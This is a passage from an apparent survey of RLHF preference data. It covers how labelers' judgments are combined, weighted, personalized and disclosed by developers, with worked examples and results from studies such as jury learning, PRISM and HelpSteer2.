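The data came from 17,280 people who had rated 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4, with five ratings per comment. The model learns from the text, the labeler's ID and traits such as race, gender and politics, and predicts how a particular person would rate a new comment. The developer describes a jury, usually of twelve. A program fills the seats at random with labelers who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings. It does this 100 times with different jurors and takes the median of the averages.

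Who holds the seats can change the outcome. Suppose a comment insults a group whose members would rate it 1.8 on average, while everyone else would rate it 0.6, and a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic. If the group has six of the twelve seats, the average is 1.2 and the comment counts as toxic. If it has three, the average is 0.9 and the comment does not.

Gordon and colleagues' model predicted individuals' ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model. A version given people's traits but not their IDs had an error of 0.81, so traits alone gave less than a third of the improvement. People in the same demographic group evidently disagree a lot, so a reward model for "women" or "conservatives" would misrepresent many of them. Traits can still help a developer check for unequal errors. The ordinary model's average error was 1.12 for Black labelers and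 0.87 for white labelers, compared with 0.65 and 0.60 for Gordon and colleagues' model.

Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analyzed 16 of them. Non-white people's share of the jury seats was 2.9 times their share of the original data. The juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary model's on 13.6% of comments, and differed more often on comments the original labelers disagreed about. The 13.6% combines the effects of changing the jury's makeup and of using a better model. Comparing the verdicts with those of a jury with the same makeup as the dataset would have separated the two effects.

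Collecting labelers' traits raises privacy problems because the most useful traits, such as sexual orientation, can be the most sensitive. Rare combinations of traits also make people easier to identify, and only 54 of the 11,262 labelers in the test data were Hispanic conservative men. Even with names removed, someone could identify labelers by matching the remaining details to other records. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning labelers about this and studying differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. The noise would probably hurt predictions for small groups most.

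The method also gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the jurors. A developer could leave out the people a comment insults, or choose racist jurors, which would make the model racist. A company could also blame the jury for an unpopular decision, even though it chose the jurors and they never saw the comment. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the makeup of the jury and letting the people affected challenge it.

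### Personalized reward models on real people

Another approach predicts what the person using the chatbot would prefer. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, give person i the reward

r_i = w_i1 × φ_1 + w_i2 × φ_2

The scoring functions φ_1 and φ_2 are the same for everyone, and only the weights w_i1 and w_i2 are personal. One function might favor detail and the other warmth, although learned functions needn't have such a clear meaning. Because only the two weights are personal, the method can work with few labels from each person.

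The method, Meta Reward Modeling, also learns good starting weights. During training, it adjusts the weights slightly to fit 10% of a person's labels, then tests the result on that person's other labels. It uses the errors to improve the starting weights and the shared functions, so that the same small adjustment will work better for the next person. People whose choices it predicts badly count more.

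Cai and colleagues tested this on 1,287 people from PRISM and 40 of OpenAI's summary labelers, using up to 100 training comparisons per OpenAI labeler. PRISM's participants were crowdworkers recruited in late 2023 for geographic and demographic diversity, according to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026). The table shows accuracy at predicting people's choices, averaged over 20 random splits of the data.

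| Reward model | PRISM | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Five earlier personalized methods | 61.5–64.4% | 64.5–68.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older text features | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer text features | 65.3% | 69.6% |

None of the earlier methods beat pooling on PRISM. The new method did, by less than a percentage point. Most of the methods it was compared with used the older text features. When the new method used those features too, it beat pooling by 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.0 on the summaries. The pooled result seems reliable, since Raj got 64.0% with a different pooled model on people left out of its training.

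With the older features, Meta Reward Modeling was right only 37.9% of the time for the tenth of PRISM participants whose choices it predicted least accurately, but that low figure may be mostly due to chance. Raj's version of the PRISM data has about 19 comparisons per person, which would leave about ten for testing. Even if a model were 65% accurate for everyone, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37% on ten comparisons each. Testing whether the model really fails some people would require far more labels per person.

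*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. Its reward model is a language model that reads a person's earlier choices, writes a description of what that person seems to want in the current conversation, and scores each response against criteria drawn from the description. It can repeat this several times and average the scores, and it can add scores based on the preferences of similar people.

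| Reward model | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| P-GenRM, one set of scores | 65.3% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM, 32 sets from the person's own history | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| P-GenRM, 16 from the person and 8 from similar people | 68.1% | 75.9% |
| P-GenRM, 8 from similar people only | 57.7% | 66.9% |

The people are real, but the researchers used a version of the data filtered to keep those whose preferences seemed suitable for personalization, so the gains would probably be smaller for an ordinary group of labelers. P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning before it scores, unlike the pooled model. The main comparison doesn't include a similarly trained reasoning model without access to the person's history, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from using that history.

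Similar people's preferences were a poor substitute for the person's own. On PRISM, using them alone did worse than pooling everyone's preferences, and adding them to the person's own gave little beyond what more repetitions gave. Demographics helped even less. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model used as the judge was 52.0% accurate on PRISM with no personal information, 53.0% with demographics and 56.2% with the person's past choices. A history of someone's conversations can also reveal much more than a list of traits, so better predictions may mean less privacy.

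The main obstacle is still that there are too few labels per person. *PerSPL* (October 2026) describes methods built to work with tens of comparisons per person and tries to supplement those comparisons with artificial labels for responses that nobody had compared. Larger general-purpose models don't reliably solve the problem. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of preferences specific to individual users, a 7-billion-parameter reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter one from the same family in all three subject areas. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalized responses. Those ratings came from trained labelers rather than the users themselves, and the labelers agreed only moderately with each other.

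### Whose scores count

Predicting individual preferences more accurately doesn't determine how to combine them. With the same predicted scores for the long, medium and short answers above, weighting by group size picks the long answer, and the worst-off rule picks the medium one. A jury with ten seats for the minority and two for the majority picks the short one, with an average score of 7.2.

Weighting groups by size still requires the developer to decide whether size means a group's share of labelers, users or the public. Checking only the overall result can hide errors within groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swapped the two groups' percentages would still correctly predict that half of all people choose A, but it would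 be badly wrong about both groups. Checking each group separately would reveal this error, although estimates for small groups are less certain.

Sometimes the developer can avoid choosing one side of a disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between covering the range of views that people hold, following a perspective that someone specifies, and giving different answers as often as people in a population would. For example, a chatbot asked whether a city should have more car-free streets could explain several positions. This doesn't work for every disagreement, because a chatbot can't both answer a dangerous question and refuse it.

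Personalization avoids the problem when the response affects only the user. Someone who likes short answers can have them without changing anyone else's. But if a user asks for help harassing a coworker, the user's predicted satisfaction is a bad guide to how to respond, and the reward model has no score for the coworker.

Liu, Shi and Sun ask whether a reward model should estimate an average, a subgroup's preferences, an individual's preferences or some robust combination. Statistics can show which of these can be estimated from the available labels, but not which one a chatbot should follow. A developer might reasonably use personal scores for length and tone and a shared score for safety, but would then have to decide whether some requests, such as one for blunt medical advice, are a matter of tone or safety.

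## What developers publish about these choices

Suppose a developer publishes the labels it used to train a reward model, and 68% of them favor cautious advice over blunt advice. An outsider who wants to know how many labelers preferred caution also has to know how the developer combined their answers:

| How the developer produced the published labels | Share of labelers who preferred caution |
|---|---|
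| One labeler per comparison | 68% |
| Majority vote of five | 60% |
| Unanimous votes of five only | 54% |

(As before, this assumes that labelers judge independently and that the comparisons are alike.)

Lambert and colleagues were broadly right to complain in 2023 that developers don't always document these choices, though developers have disclosed more than the complaint suggests. Developers have often described a rule without giving the numbers that would show how much difference it made.

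### Six projects compared

The table covers four company projects and two datasets. The projects are InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 assistant, Meta's Llama 2 (*Llama 2*, 2023), and Nvidia's HelpSteer2. The datasets, MultiPref and PRISM, let outsiders see individual judgments.

| Project | Labelers | Overlap | Combination rule | Scale calibration | Labeler IDs | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
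| InstructGPT | About 40 | Mostly 1 | Pool all pairs, drop ties | Trained on rankings, not ratings | Used internally | Anonymous survey, 19 replies |
| Anthropic, 2022 | About 30 regulars and a second group | Usually 1 | Pool with equal weights, drop the weakest preferences | Trained on choices, not their strength | Used internally | Anonymous survey |
| Llama 2 | – | More than 1 for at least some | Pool, with a margin for strength | – | – | – |
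| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | 3 to 5 | Average the three closest ratings | Labelers rated both responses in sequence | None with the individual labels | US-based, fluent in English |
| MultiPref | 227 | 4 | Individual labels available | Left to the user | Available | Ordinary or expert labeler |
| PRISM | 1,394 in Raj's study | Usually 1 | Individual ratings available | Left to the user | Available | Linked to each person |

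A dash means that Meta's description of how it collected preferences doesn't cover the point. The overlap entry for Llama 2 is an inference from Meta's report that its labelers agreed more often when the two responses were clearly different. Meta could only know this if several people had judged some of the same comparisons.

None of the four companies described correcting for each labeler's average score or spread. HelpSteer2 comes closest to mentioning calibration. Wang and colleagues had each labeler rate both responses to a prompt one after the other, which they thought would produce "more calibrated" scores. That may make one person's two ratings more consistent, but it doesn't make a generous labeler's 3 equivalent to a harsh labeler's 3. The lack of correction matters less for InstructGPT and Anthropic, because both trained on comparisons.

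OpenAI and Anthropic clearly knew which worker had given each label, because both published analyses that require some form of labeler ID. Ouyang and colleagues divided OpenAI's labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the left-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had learned from. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 of Anthropic's workers had supplied about 80% of the data. Other developers may also have labeler IDs, even if their papers don't mention them.

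### Rules without the numbers

OpenAI's paper reprints a long excerpt from its labeling instructions, which tells labelers that for most tasks, being truthful and harmless matters more than being helpful. OpenAI used those instructions for the final evaluations. It told labelers to put helpfulness first when they were producing the training data. Ouyang and colleagues explain this difference, but a reader who saw only the excerpt would get the training priorities backwards. The instructions also changed during the project, so two labels for the same comparison could reflect different standards if labelers gave them at different times.

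For Meta's safety data, labelers chose the better of two responses, and Meta also recorded whether each response was safe. Meta excluded every comparison in which labelers chose an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer response. Labelers chose a safe response over an unsafe one in 18% of the remaining comparisons. Both responses were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%. These figures leave out the excluded comparisons, so they don't show how often labelers preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

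The rule may well have been sensible, but that depends on how often labelers preferred the unsafe response. If they did so in 1% of comparisons, the exclusions probably removed mistakes. At 20%, Meta was deleting a widespread preference for helpfulness over caution, which readers should know.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had labelers rate the strength of each preference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and trained only on comparisons rated in the top two. Differences in how people use a scale therefore matter again, even though the final labels are simple choices. Suppose Ben prefers cautious answers and uses the top two levels for 60% of his choices. Ana prefers blunt answers just as much but uses those levels for only 20%. If each labels 100 comparisons, training keeps 60 of Ben's labels and 20 of Ana's. The best-fitting score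 gap is then log(60/20), or 1.10 in favor of caution, although the two people were evenly split.

Anthropic's rule of dropping the weakest preferences has the same effect on a smaller scale. To calculate the effect of either rule, an outsider would also need to know how often each labeler used each level.

Some of Anthropic's preference labels came from workers' edits rather than from choices between two model responses. Late in the project, workers hired through the freelancing site Upwork could edit a response, and Anthropic recorded the edited version as better than the original, assuming the edit had improved it. Bai and colleagues say this affected less than 10% of the data from that phase.

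Developers also reuse preference data from each other's labelers. Meta listed about 2.9 million comparisons for training Llama 2's reward models, of which it collected only 1.4 million itself. The rest included about 166,000 from Anthropic, 177,000 summary comparisons from OpenAI and over a million from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Meta mixed these sources in different proportions for its helpfulness and safety models, so the raw counts don't show how much each source influenced them. But a full account of whose preferences shaped Llama 2 would have to include people Meta never hired, and it would have the same gaps as the earlier projects' records.

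(Wang and colleagues were therefore a little harsh when they wrote that Meta had "only disclosed the use of over 1 million binary comparisons" for Llama 2. Meta also described its preference levels, its training loss and its sources. What they rightly missed was detail about the people.)

### What outsiders can't do without labeler IDs

Nvidia first released HelpSteer2 with only combined ratings, then later released the individual ratings without labeler IDs. Researchers can now see where people disagreed, and Zhang and colleagues used the individual ratings to study why. But without labeler IDs, researchers can't work out whether the disagreement came from opinions or from rating habits.

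A small example shows why. Ana and Ben each rate 100 responses from 0 to 4, and every response gets one 4 and one 2. There are at least two ways this could have happened:

| | Ana's ratings | Ben's ratings | After subtracting each person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different scales | All 4s | All 2s | No disagreement left |
| Different opinions | 4 for half the responses, 2 for the rest | The reverse | They disagree about every response |

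If the developer shuffles the two ratings for each response and removes the IDs, the released data is identical in both cases, so no statistical method can tell the cases apart, however many responses there are. For the same reason, outsiders can't check whether one careless person gave many of the outlying ratings or many careful people gave one each.

The lack of IDs has already misled researchers. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the six list positions they used as stand-ins for HelpSteer2's labelers weren't the real people. But elsewhere in the paper they described the dataset as the work of six annotators, and concluded that labelers vary in reliability "even within small and curated groups". Nvidia had hired about 1,000 people. (It had also described using at most five labelers per response, so it isn't clear why there is a sixth position.)

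Labeler IDs would also help explain Nvidia's own agreement figures. On helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after a set of improvements, and to 0.791 after Nvidia dropped the prompts on which labelers still differed widely. The improvements included clarifying the guidelines on edge cases, which can make people agree more, and removing outlying ratings and labelers, which raises agreement by selection. An outsider can't tell from the published averages how much of the first increase came from each, but could estimate it with the original ratings, the IDs and the dates.

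### Why developers disclose so little

OpenAI reports that most InstructGPT comparisons had one labeler to save money, so there was usually no vote to describe. Anthropic's comparisons also usually had one labeler, because the person talking with the model chose between its responses. Using one labeler per comparison doesn't explain why developers rarely publish how many labels each person gave. Those counts matter because pooling gives more influence to people who label more, and developers can count labels whether or not people label the same comparisons.

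Anthropic also explained why it had no good measure of its workers' reliability. It tried having them review each other's conversations, but workers who discussed harder topics got lower agreement scores because choosing between responses was more difficult. The models also kept changing, so scores from different weeks weren't comparable. Bai and colleagues did report that workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

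The use of outside vendors may also explain some gaps in what developers publish, though this is only partly documented. For HelpSteer2, Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation and removed labelers it considered untrustworthy. Wang and colleagues reported these steps but not the threshold for judging a labeler untrustworthy. A developer may sometimes not know exactly what its vendor did, but the paper doesn't establish that Nvidia lacked this information. When Meta collected example answers for Llama 2, it found that different vendors' data led to "markedly different" model performance, but it didn't name the vendors in that discussion.

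Trade secrecy is a plausible reason for these omissions, but the evidence is indirect. Anthropic told workers, in its instructions for provoking bad behavior, that the project was confidential and that they shouldn't share details. Yet Anthropic published those instructions, released its helpfulness data and hoped such releases would become standard practice. Lambert and colleagues mentioned "competitive reasons", but they were explaining why developers skip certain tests of the underlying language models. A company that considers its labeling methods valuable has a motive to keep them private, though that doesn't show why a particular company left out a particular fact.

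Privacy clearly limited what OpenAI and Anthropic could publish about demographics. Both used anonymous surveys, and Anthropic collected no identifying information alongside the answers. OpenAI's nationality percentages fit 18 replies, including one from a Zimbabwean and one from a Uruguayan. If OpenAI had linked nationality to labels, anyone who knew the team could have looked up every choice those two people made. Privacy is a weaker reason to leave out random labeler codes with no demographics attached, and MultiPref includes such codes for its 227 labelers. Nvidia released no codes, and we can only infer whether privacy was the reason.

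The remaining explanation is that nobody expects developers to publish more. Coyne found in 2026 that the reasons developers give for their choices about labelers are "often partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated". He based this on a reading of landmark papers, not a systematic count, and he criticizes missing reasons more than missing facts. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it gave every comparison equal weight and ignored the strength of preferences beyond the initial cut-off, but it didn't explain why.

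Missing reasons matter because of a problem Coyne calls misattribution. A company may tell the public that independent labelers decided what counts as harmful, when it hired people who agreed with it and overruled the others. If the model then causes harm, the labelers appear partly responsible, although the company kept control. Outsiders can test the company's account only if the company publishes how it chose labelers and what it did when they disagreed with it.

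### When AI models do the labeling

Developers now use feedback from AI models as well as human preference labels. Coyne still describes RLHF as the dominant method for aligning language models with people's goals, but he calls AI feedback a major new trend. With AI feedback, a language model compares the responses in place of a human labeler. This is much cheaper, and in early studies the results were about as good as those from human labels, or better. In one version, constitutional AI, the model judges responses against principles written by people.

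These claims are about the field as a whole, not about how much any particular model depends on human labels. Counting labels wouldn't show this either, because a developer might use a small set of human comparisons to train an AI judge that then labels millions more, or use human labels only for the hardest prompts.

Nvidia's results from 2024 show how close the two kinds of data already were. On RewardBench, a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2's human ratings scored 88.8%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on data generated with GPT-4 scored 90.8%, and Nvidia's own 340-billion-parameter model, also trained on HelpSteer2, scored 92.0%. The three models differed in size and training method as well as data, so this isn't a fair test of people against machines. It does show that a developer could get a competitive reward model without recruiting a thousand people. (It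 might also break a contract, since many AI companies forbid customers from using model outputs to build competing models.)

Written principles make disclosure easier in one respect, because a developer can publish the whole list and readers can see which values it chose. Readers still can't see how the AI judge interprets a word such as "harmful". Coyne points out that the judge relies on its training text for this, and that text may reflect community standards, independent moral arguments or a mixture. Earlier human labels may also have shaped the judge. Readers of the published principles therefore know who set the standard, but not whose judgment the model applies in hard cases.

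Developers also choose who writes the principles. In collective constitutional AI, a body selected to represent the public, rather than the company, writes them. In inverse constitutional AI, a language model infers them from people's preference labels. This could make a large set of labels easier to understand, but if the labels had already been combined by majority vote, the principles would describe the majority's preferences.

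### Forms, scorecards and legal duties

CrowdWorkSheets, a 2022 questionnaire for people who build crowdsourced datasets, is one proposed way to document these decisions. It asks how they designed the task, chose the annotators and assessed quality, and how individual responses relate to the final labels. Developers most often leave that last question unanswered. The questionnaire's main limit is that developers fill it in themselves. A truthful answer such as "we combined several labels to reduce noise" would not give an outsider enough information to fill in the right-hand column of this section's opening table.

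Lambert and colleagues recommended Reward Reports, which all three of them had helped to propose. These reports document systems that learn by reinforcement, and developers keep updating them as they refine a system and its goals. This suits preference data, because instructions, labelers and models all change during a project. A Reward Report would have been a natural place for OpenAI to record when it changed its instructions. But regular updates take more work than a one-off paper, and a report about the system's overall goals could still omit the rule for handling a 3-to-2 vote.

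Lambert and colleagues also worried about developers keeping reward models private. Outsiders can probe a closed chatbot by talking to it, but they can't probe a private reward model, which the developer may reuse to train later models. Releasing the reward model would let researchers test which responses it favors, but it wouldn't reveal how the developer combined the labels, because different mixtures of people and rules can produce the same scores.

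If developers released every individual label with a stable code for each labeler, researchers could answer most of the questions in this section. They could compare combination rules, estimate reliability and correct for differences in how labelers use the scale. Huang and colleagues tested their method on only two datasets, partly because so few public ones have several labels per comparison. But such releases would reduce labelers' privacy. A code links everything a person did, and in a project like Anthropic's, labelers also wrote their side of the conversations. A few remarks about a job, a town or an illness could identify a labeler even if the data included no names.

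A developer that can't accept this risk could publish a summary for each labeler, with the number of labels, the average and spread of the ratings, and how often the labeler agreed with others. In the 4s and 2s example, the averages alone would show whether Ana and Ben had different scales or different opinions. Developers with small teams would still need to be careful, and researchers couldn't use summaries to test a new combination rule. To allow such tests, the developer could give selected researchers access to the full data under a confidentiality agreement.

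Public scorecards have concentrated on working conditions. The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers led by a Stanford group launched in 2023, had seven indicators on data labor. Topics included who employs the workers, where they live, what they earn and what instructions they receive. This information would help show whose preferences a developer collected, but a developer could have satisfied all seven indicators without revealing how many people judged each comparison or what it did when they disagreed.

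The EU's AI Act requires disclosure, though mostly to regulators. Providers of general-purpose models must document where their training data came from and how they selected and cleaned it, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. Some open-source models are exempt. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice also covers the methods and resources used to annotate data. That is the closest it comes to labelers, and it doesn't specifically cover how many people rated each item, how their ratings were combined or whether they were adjusted.

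The public is entitled to less information. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, which the Act's preamble describes as broad in scope instead of technically detailed, with allowance for trade secrets. A summary that mentions human feedback as a source could be accurate and still omit how the provider combined it.

### Facts that would let an outsider reconstruct the process

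Most of what an outsider needs would fit on a page or two:

- How many labelers took part, how the developer or vendor chose them, and what share of the labels each one gave.
- The instructions for each stage, with dates.
- How many people judged each comparison, and what prompted the developer to ask for extra labels.
- What the developer did with split votes, ties, weak preferences and labels it disagreed with, including how many labels remained after each step.
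- Why it removed labelers, and how many of their labels it discarded.
- The formula for any weights, margins or corrections to people's ratings.
- Which labels came from other datasets or AI judges, and how heavily each source counted in training.

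## Whose preferences the trained model reflects

A chatbot's leanings can come from the people who labeled its answers, the rule that combined their labels, or the language model the developer started with. Researchers have measured each influence, though rarely in the same experiment.

### People who label more count more

A pooled reward model is trained to minimize the total loss over all comparisons, so each person's preferences count in proportion to how many comparisons they labeled. Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data at Anthropic, which gave these workers an average weight of about 4% each.

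Suppose 100 people label 10,000 comparisons between cautious and blunt advice. Twenty of them label 400 each, or 80% of the total, and the other eighty label 25 each. Six of the twenty and sixty of the eighty prefer cautious advice.

| Weighting | Share for caution | Score gap in favor of caution | Effective number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label counts equally | 39% | −0.45 | 31 |
| No person counts for more than 100 labels | 52.5% | 0.10 | 64 |
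| Every person counts equally | 66% | 0.66 | 100 |

Two-thirds of the people prefer caution, but the pooled model scores blunt advice higher. The last column is 1/Σs², where s is each person's share of the total weight. It gives the number of equally weighted people whose average opinion would be about as precise. If 20 people supply 80% of the labels, this number can't exceed 31, however many others supply the rest. (Bai and colleagues counted before they had settled on their regular workers, so the shares in the final dataset may have been different.)

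To count labelers equally, a developer can divide the loss on each label by the number of labels its labeler gave. This requires labeler IDs, and it gives a lot of influence to people who barely took part. Each label from someone who gave three would count about 133 times as much as a label from someone who gave 400. A cap is a reasonable compromise. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving members of a minority group more weight when a response mainly affects that group.

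A developer can also limit the problem while collecting the data. PRISM asked each participant for six conversations, but the people whose ratings Raj analyzed had each given between 6 and 144 ratings.

### Testing on labelers the model hasn't seen

To check whether InstructGPT's reward model had learned only the tastes of particular labelers, Ouyang and colleagues left a fifth of them out of training. The model's accuracy was only slightly lower for the labelers left out (69.6%) than for the others (72.4%). Pairs of these labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the model predicted the left-out labelers' choices nearly as well as another labeler would have.

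But the stranger had passed the same screening as the other workers. In the earlier example, 70 of the hundred applicants preferred caution. The developer hired 60 of those 70, along with 10 applicants who preferred bluntness. A reward model that always favors caution agrees with 86% of the people hired, and with about the same share of any random fifth of them. It agrees with 70% of all applicants and only 33% of those the developer turned away.

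OpenAI also hired some labelers from the same vendors without screening them, and they strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, just as the screened labelers did. The choice was easy, and people with very different values could agree on it. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 replies with three more writing prompts, none of which mentions a frog.

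High average accuracy can also hide disagreement between groups of workers. If 5% of comparisons involve a contested value, a group that disagrees with the model on all of them lowers the model's accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

Leaving out a fifth of the labelers in the test also left other influences unchanged. OpenAI's customers wrote many of the prompts, and for most of the project these customers came from a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions, and more than 96% of the data was in English.

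### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues varied who did the labeling while keeping the prompts and the number of ratings the same. They used the ratings from their experiment on combination rules to tune separate copies of seven small models on different groups' feedback. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers.

| Ratings used for tuning | Quality scored | Average difference, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
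|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |

All three differences were statistically significant but small, and none of the models differed significantly on the quality it hadn't been tuned for. For toxicity, averaging the ratings instead of taking the most common one had changed the result by 0.071, twice as much as using women's ratings instead of men's.

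The emotional awareness results are hard to interpret. Conservatives and Black participants had rated the same responses as more emotionally aware than liberals and White participants did, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower. Generous ratings may do less to improve a model during tuning. Or GPT-4o-mini may judge emotional awareness more as White liberals do, in which case a model tuned on Black participants' ratings might seem more emotionally aware to Black users and still score lower. Having members of each group rate both models would have settled the question.

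Ali and colleagues also chose which contrasts to emphasize after seeing where the groups' ratings differed. All the prompts concerned gender, and the participants came only from the United States and Germany. The results show that the choice of raters can change a model, but these limits make them a poor guide to how much it changes models in general.

People within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and content analysts usually discard data with an alpha below 0.67. A model tuned on women's preferences, for example, therefore learns an average that many women would reject.

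### Differences between individuals

Raj's study of rating scales also found that group membership explained little of the variation in how generously PRISM participants rated responses. Of the six characteristics he examined, only gender was clearly related to generosity, and it explained 1.8% of the variation.

For two equally large groups, that is a gap of about 3 points on PRISM's 100-point scale, so hiring only men or only women would move the average by about 1.5 points. Individuals differ much more, with a standard deviation of almost 11 points. The average of a random sample of 31 people, the effective number in the example above, would typically be off by about 2 points, so chance in who is hired for a small team can shift the average more than the team's gender balance does.

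Raj's result is about how people use the scale, and two people who use it identically can still want different answers. But in the jury-learning experiment described earlier, demographics were also a weak predictor of people's opinions about toxicity.

### Who chooses the best model

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated their responses. Participants could talk about anything, but the researchers encouraged some conversations about values and controversial subjects. With these ratings, the researchers could examine how a ranking of the models would change with different participants.

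Model rankings changed a lot between regions. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because each region had far fewer participants than the full study. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, results varied so much between samples that support was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models.

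How well a model did also depended on the topic. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. People from different groups raised different topics. US participants asked about abortion more than people from any other region, and older people asked about elections more than younger people did. Changing the participants would therefore change the prompts, and possibly which model won, even if everyone judged answers in the same way.

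Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. A random group of 10 to 100 people picked the model with the highest average rating, and the researchers measured how well the rest of the population liked it. Smaller groups tended to choose worse models. In the US sample, a group of 100 men made a worse choice than a representative group of 100 did, both for the population as a whole and for people who weren't men. A group of 100 White people made a better choice than the representative group for the population on average but a worse one for people who weren't White, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the harm.

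The most popular model in the US was people's first choice 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That is surely right, but 45% is a larger share than it sounds, because participants usually chose among four models. If the other three had split the remaining 55% evenly, and people chose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the favorite would have won 71% of its pairwise comparisons.

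### Preferences that labelers never get to express

Labelers can choose only among the responses they see, and language models usually write those responses. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss," and a labeler compares two possible responses. A religious labeler might want an answer that mentions faith. If both responses are secular, that labeler picks the better secular one, and the label may be identical to an atheist's. Weighting or combining the labels differently cannot recover the labeler's preference for an answer that mentions faith.

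Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often this could happen. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, with four responses to each. For most prompts, the researchers chose three of the responses to represent the two ends and the middle of one of two scales of values. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from security ("survival") to self-expression. The fourth response was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

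People's choices were spread over both scales, with only 41% of their scores in the secular, self-expressive corner. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their average scores fell in that corner. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

The 41% doesn't mean that 59% of people disliked the models' answers. The main analysis left out every choice of the ordinary Llama response, so it excluded the cases where people preferred a typical chatbot's answer. It also averaged only about seven choices per person on each scale, so few that even people who clicked at random would have been spread over all four corners.

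There is stronger evidence that the models' answers are narrow. When a model wrote four responses to the same prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one emphasized security only 30% of the time. Making the models' word choice more random didn't reliably help. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Models tuned on comparisons between such responses also learned all four kinds of values better. Prompting one model this way was more useful than having 21 models answer independently.

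The team used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons from the same five countries. More than 2,500 of its response sets have labels from at least ten people each, so researchers can also study how those people disagreed.

Adding more varied responses doesn't settle which response should win. As the Pell Grant example showed, a pooled model's scores depend on which responses are compared. A developer who adds responses to represent neglected views can therefore also change how the model ranks the existing ones.

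### Reward models' answers to opinion polls

Researchers can find out whose views a trained reward model favors by having it score every possible answer to survey questions. Elle (2025) did this with seven public reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives*, using questions from US opinion polls with results for 60 demographic groups, along with data from PRISM.

The method turns a model's scores into percentages by dividing e^score for each answer by the sum of e^score over all answers. It then measures how close these percentages are to a group's answers, with 1 meaning a perfect match. On PRISM, the match with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models.

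It would be a mistake to read 0.930 as meaning that a model shares people's opinions. Suppose 45% of a group answer "a lot" to a poll question, 35% "some" and 20% "none". Using Elle's formula for answers that have an order:

| Scores for the three answers | Percentages they imply | Match with the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.84 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 37%, 33%, 30% | 0.91 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.88 |

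The first two models rank the answers in the same order as the group. The third gives every answer the same percentage, but it gets a higher figure than the first because evenly spread percentages are never very far from anyone's. A reward model may therefore get a high figure only because it gives similar scores to everything.

Elle puts more weight on which groups each model matched best, and the seven models were fairly consistent on this. Their rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67, with higher correlations for rankings by income (0.91) and political party (0.83). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The worst matches were with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

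The measure itself could also produce this pattern. Groups whose members are divided will be closer to a model with weak opinions than groups whose members mostly agree, which might explain why people at the political extremes scored poorly. Comparing the results with those of a model that scores every answer equally would show how much of the pattern remains after accounting for this effect.

Elle also told the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group. The instruction had little effect, and most models matched the groups better without it. The audit mainly used 2024 results from models that are now old, so newer ones may respond differently.

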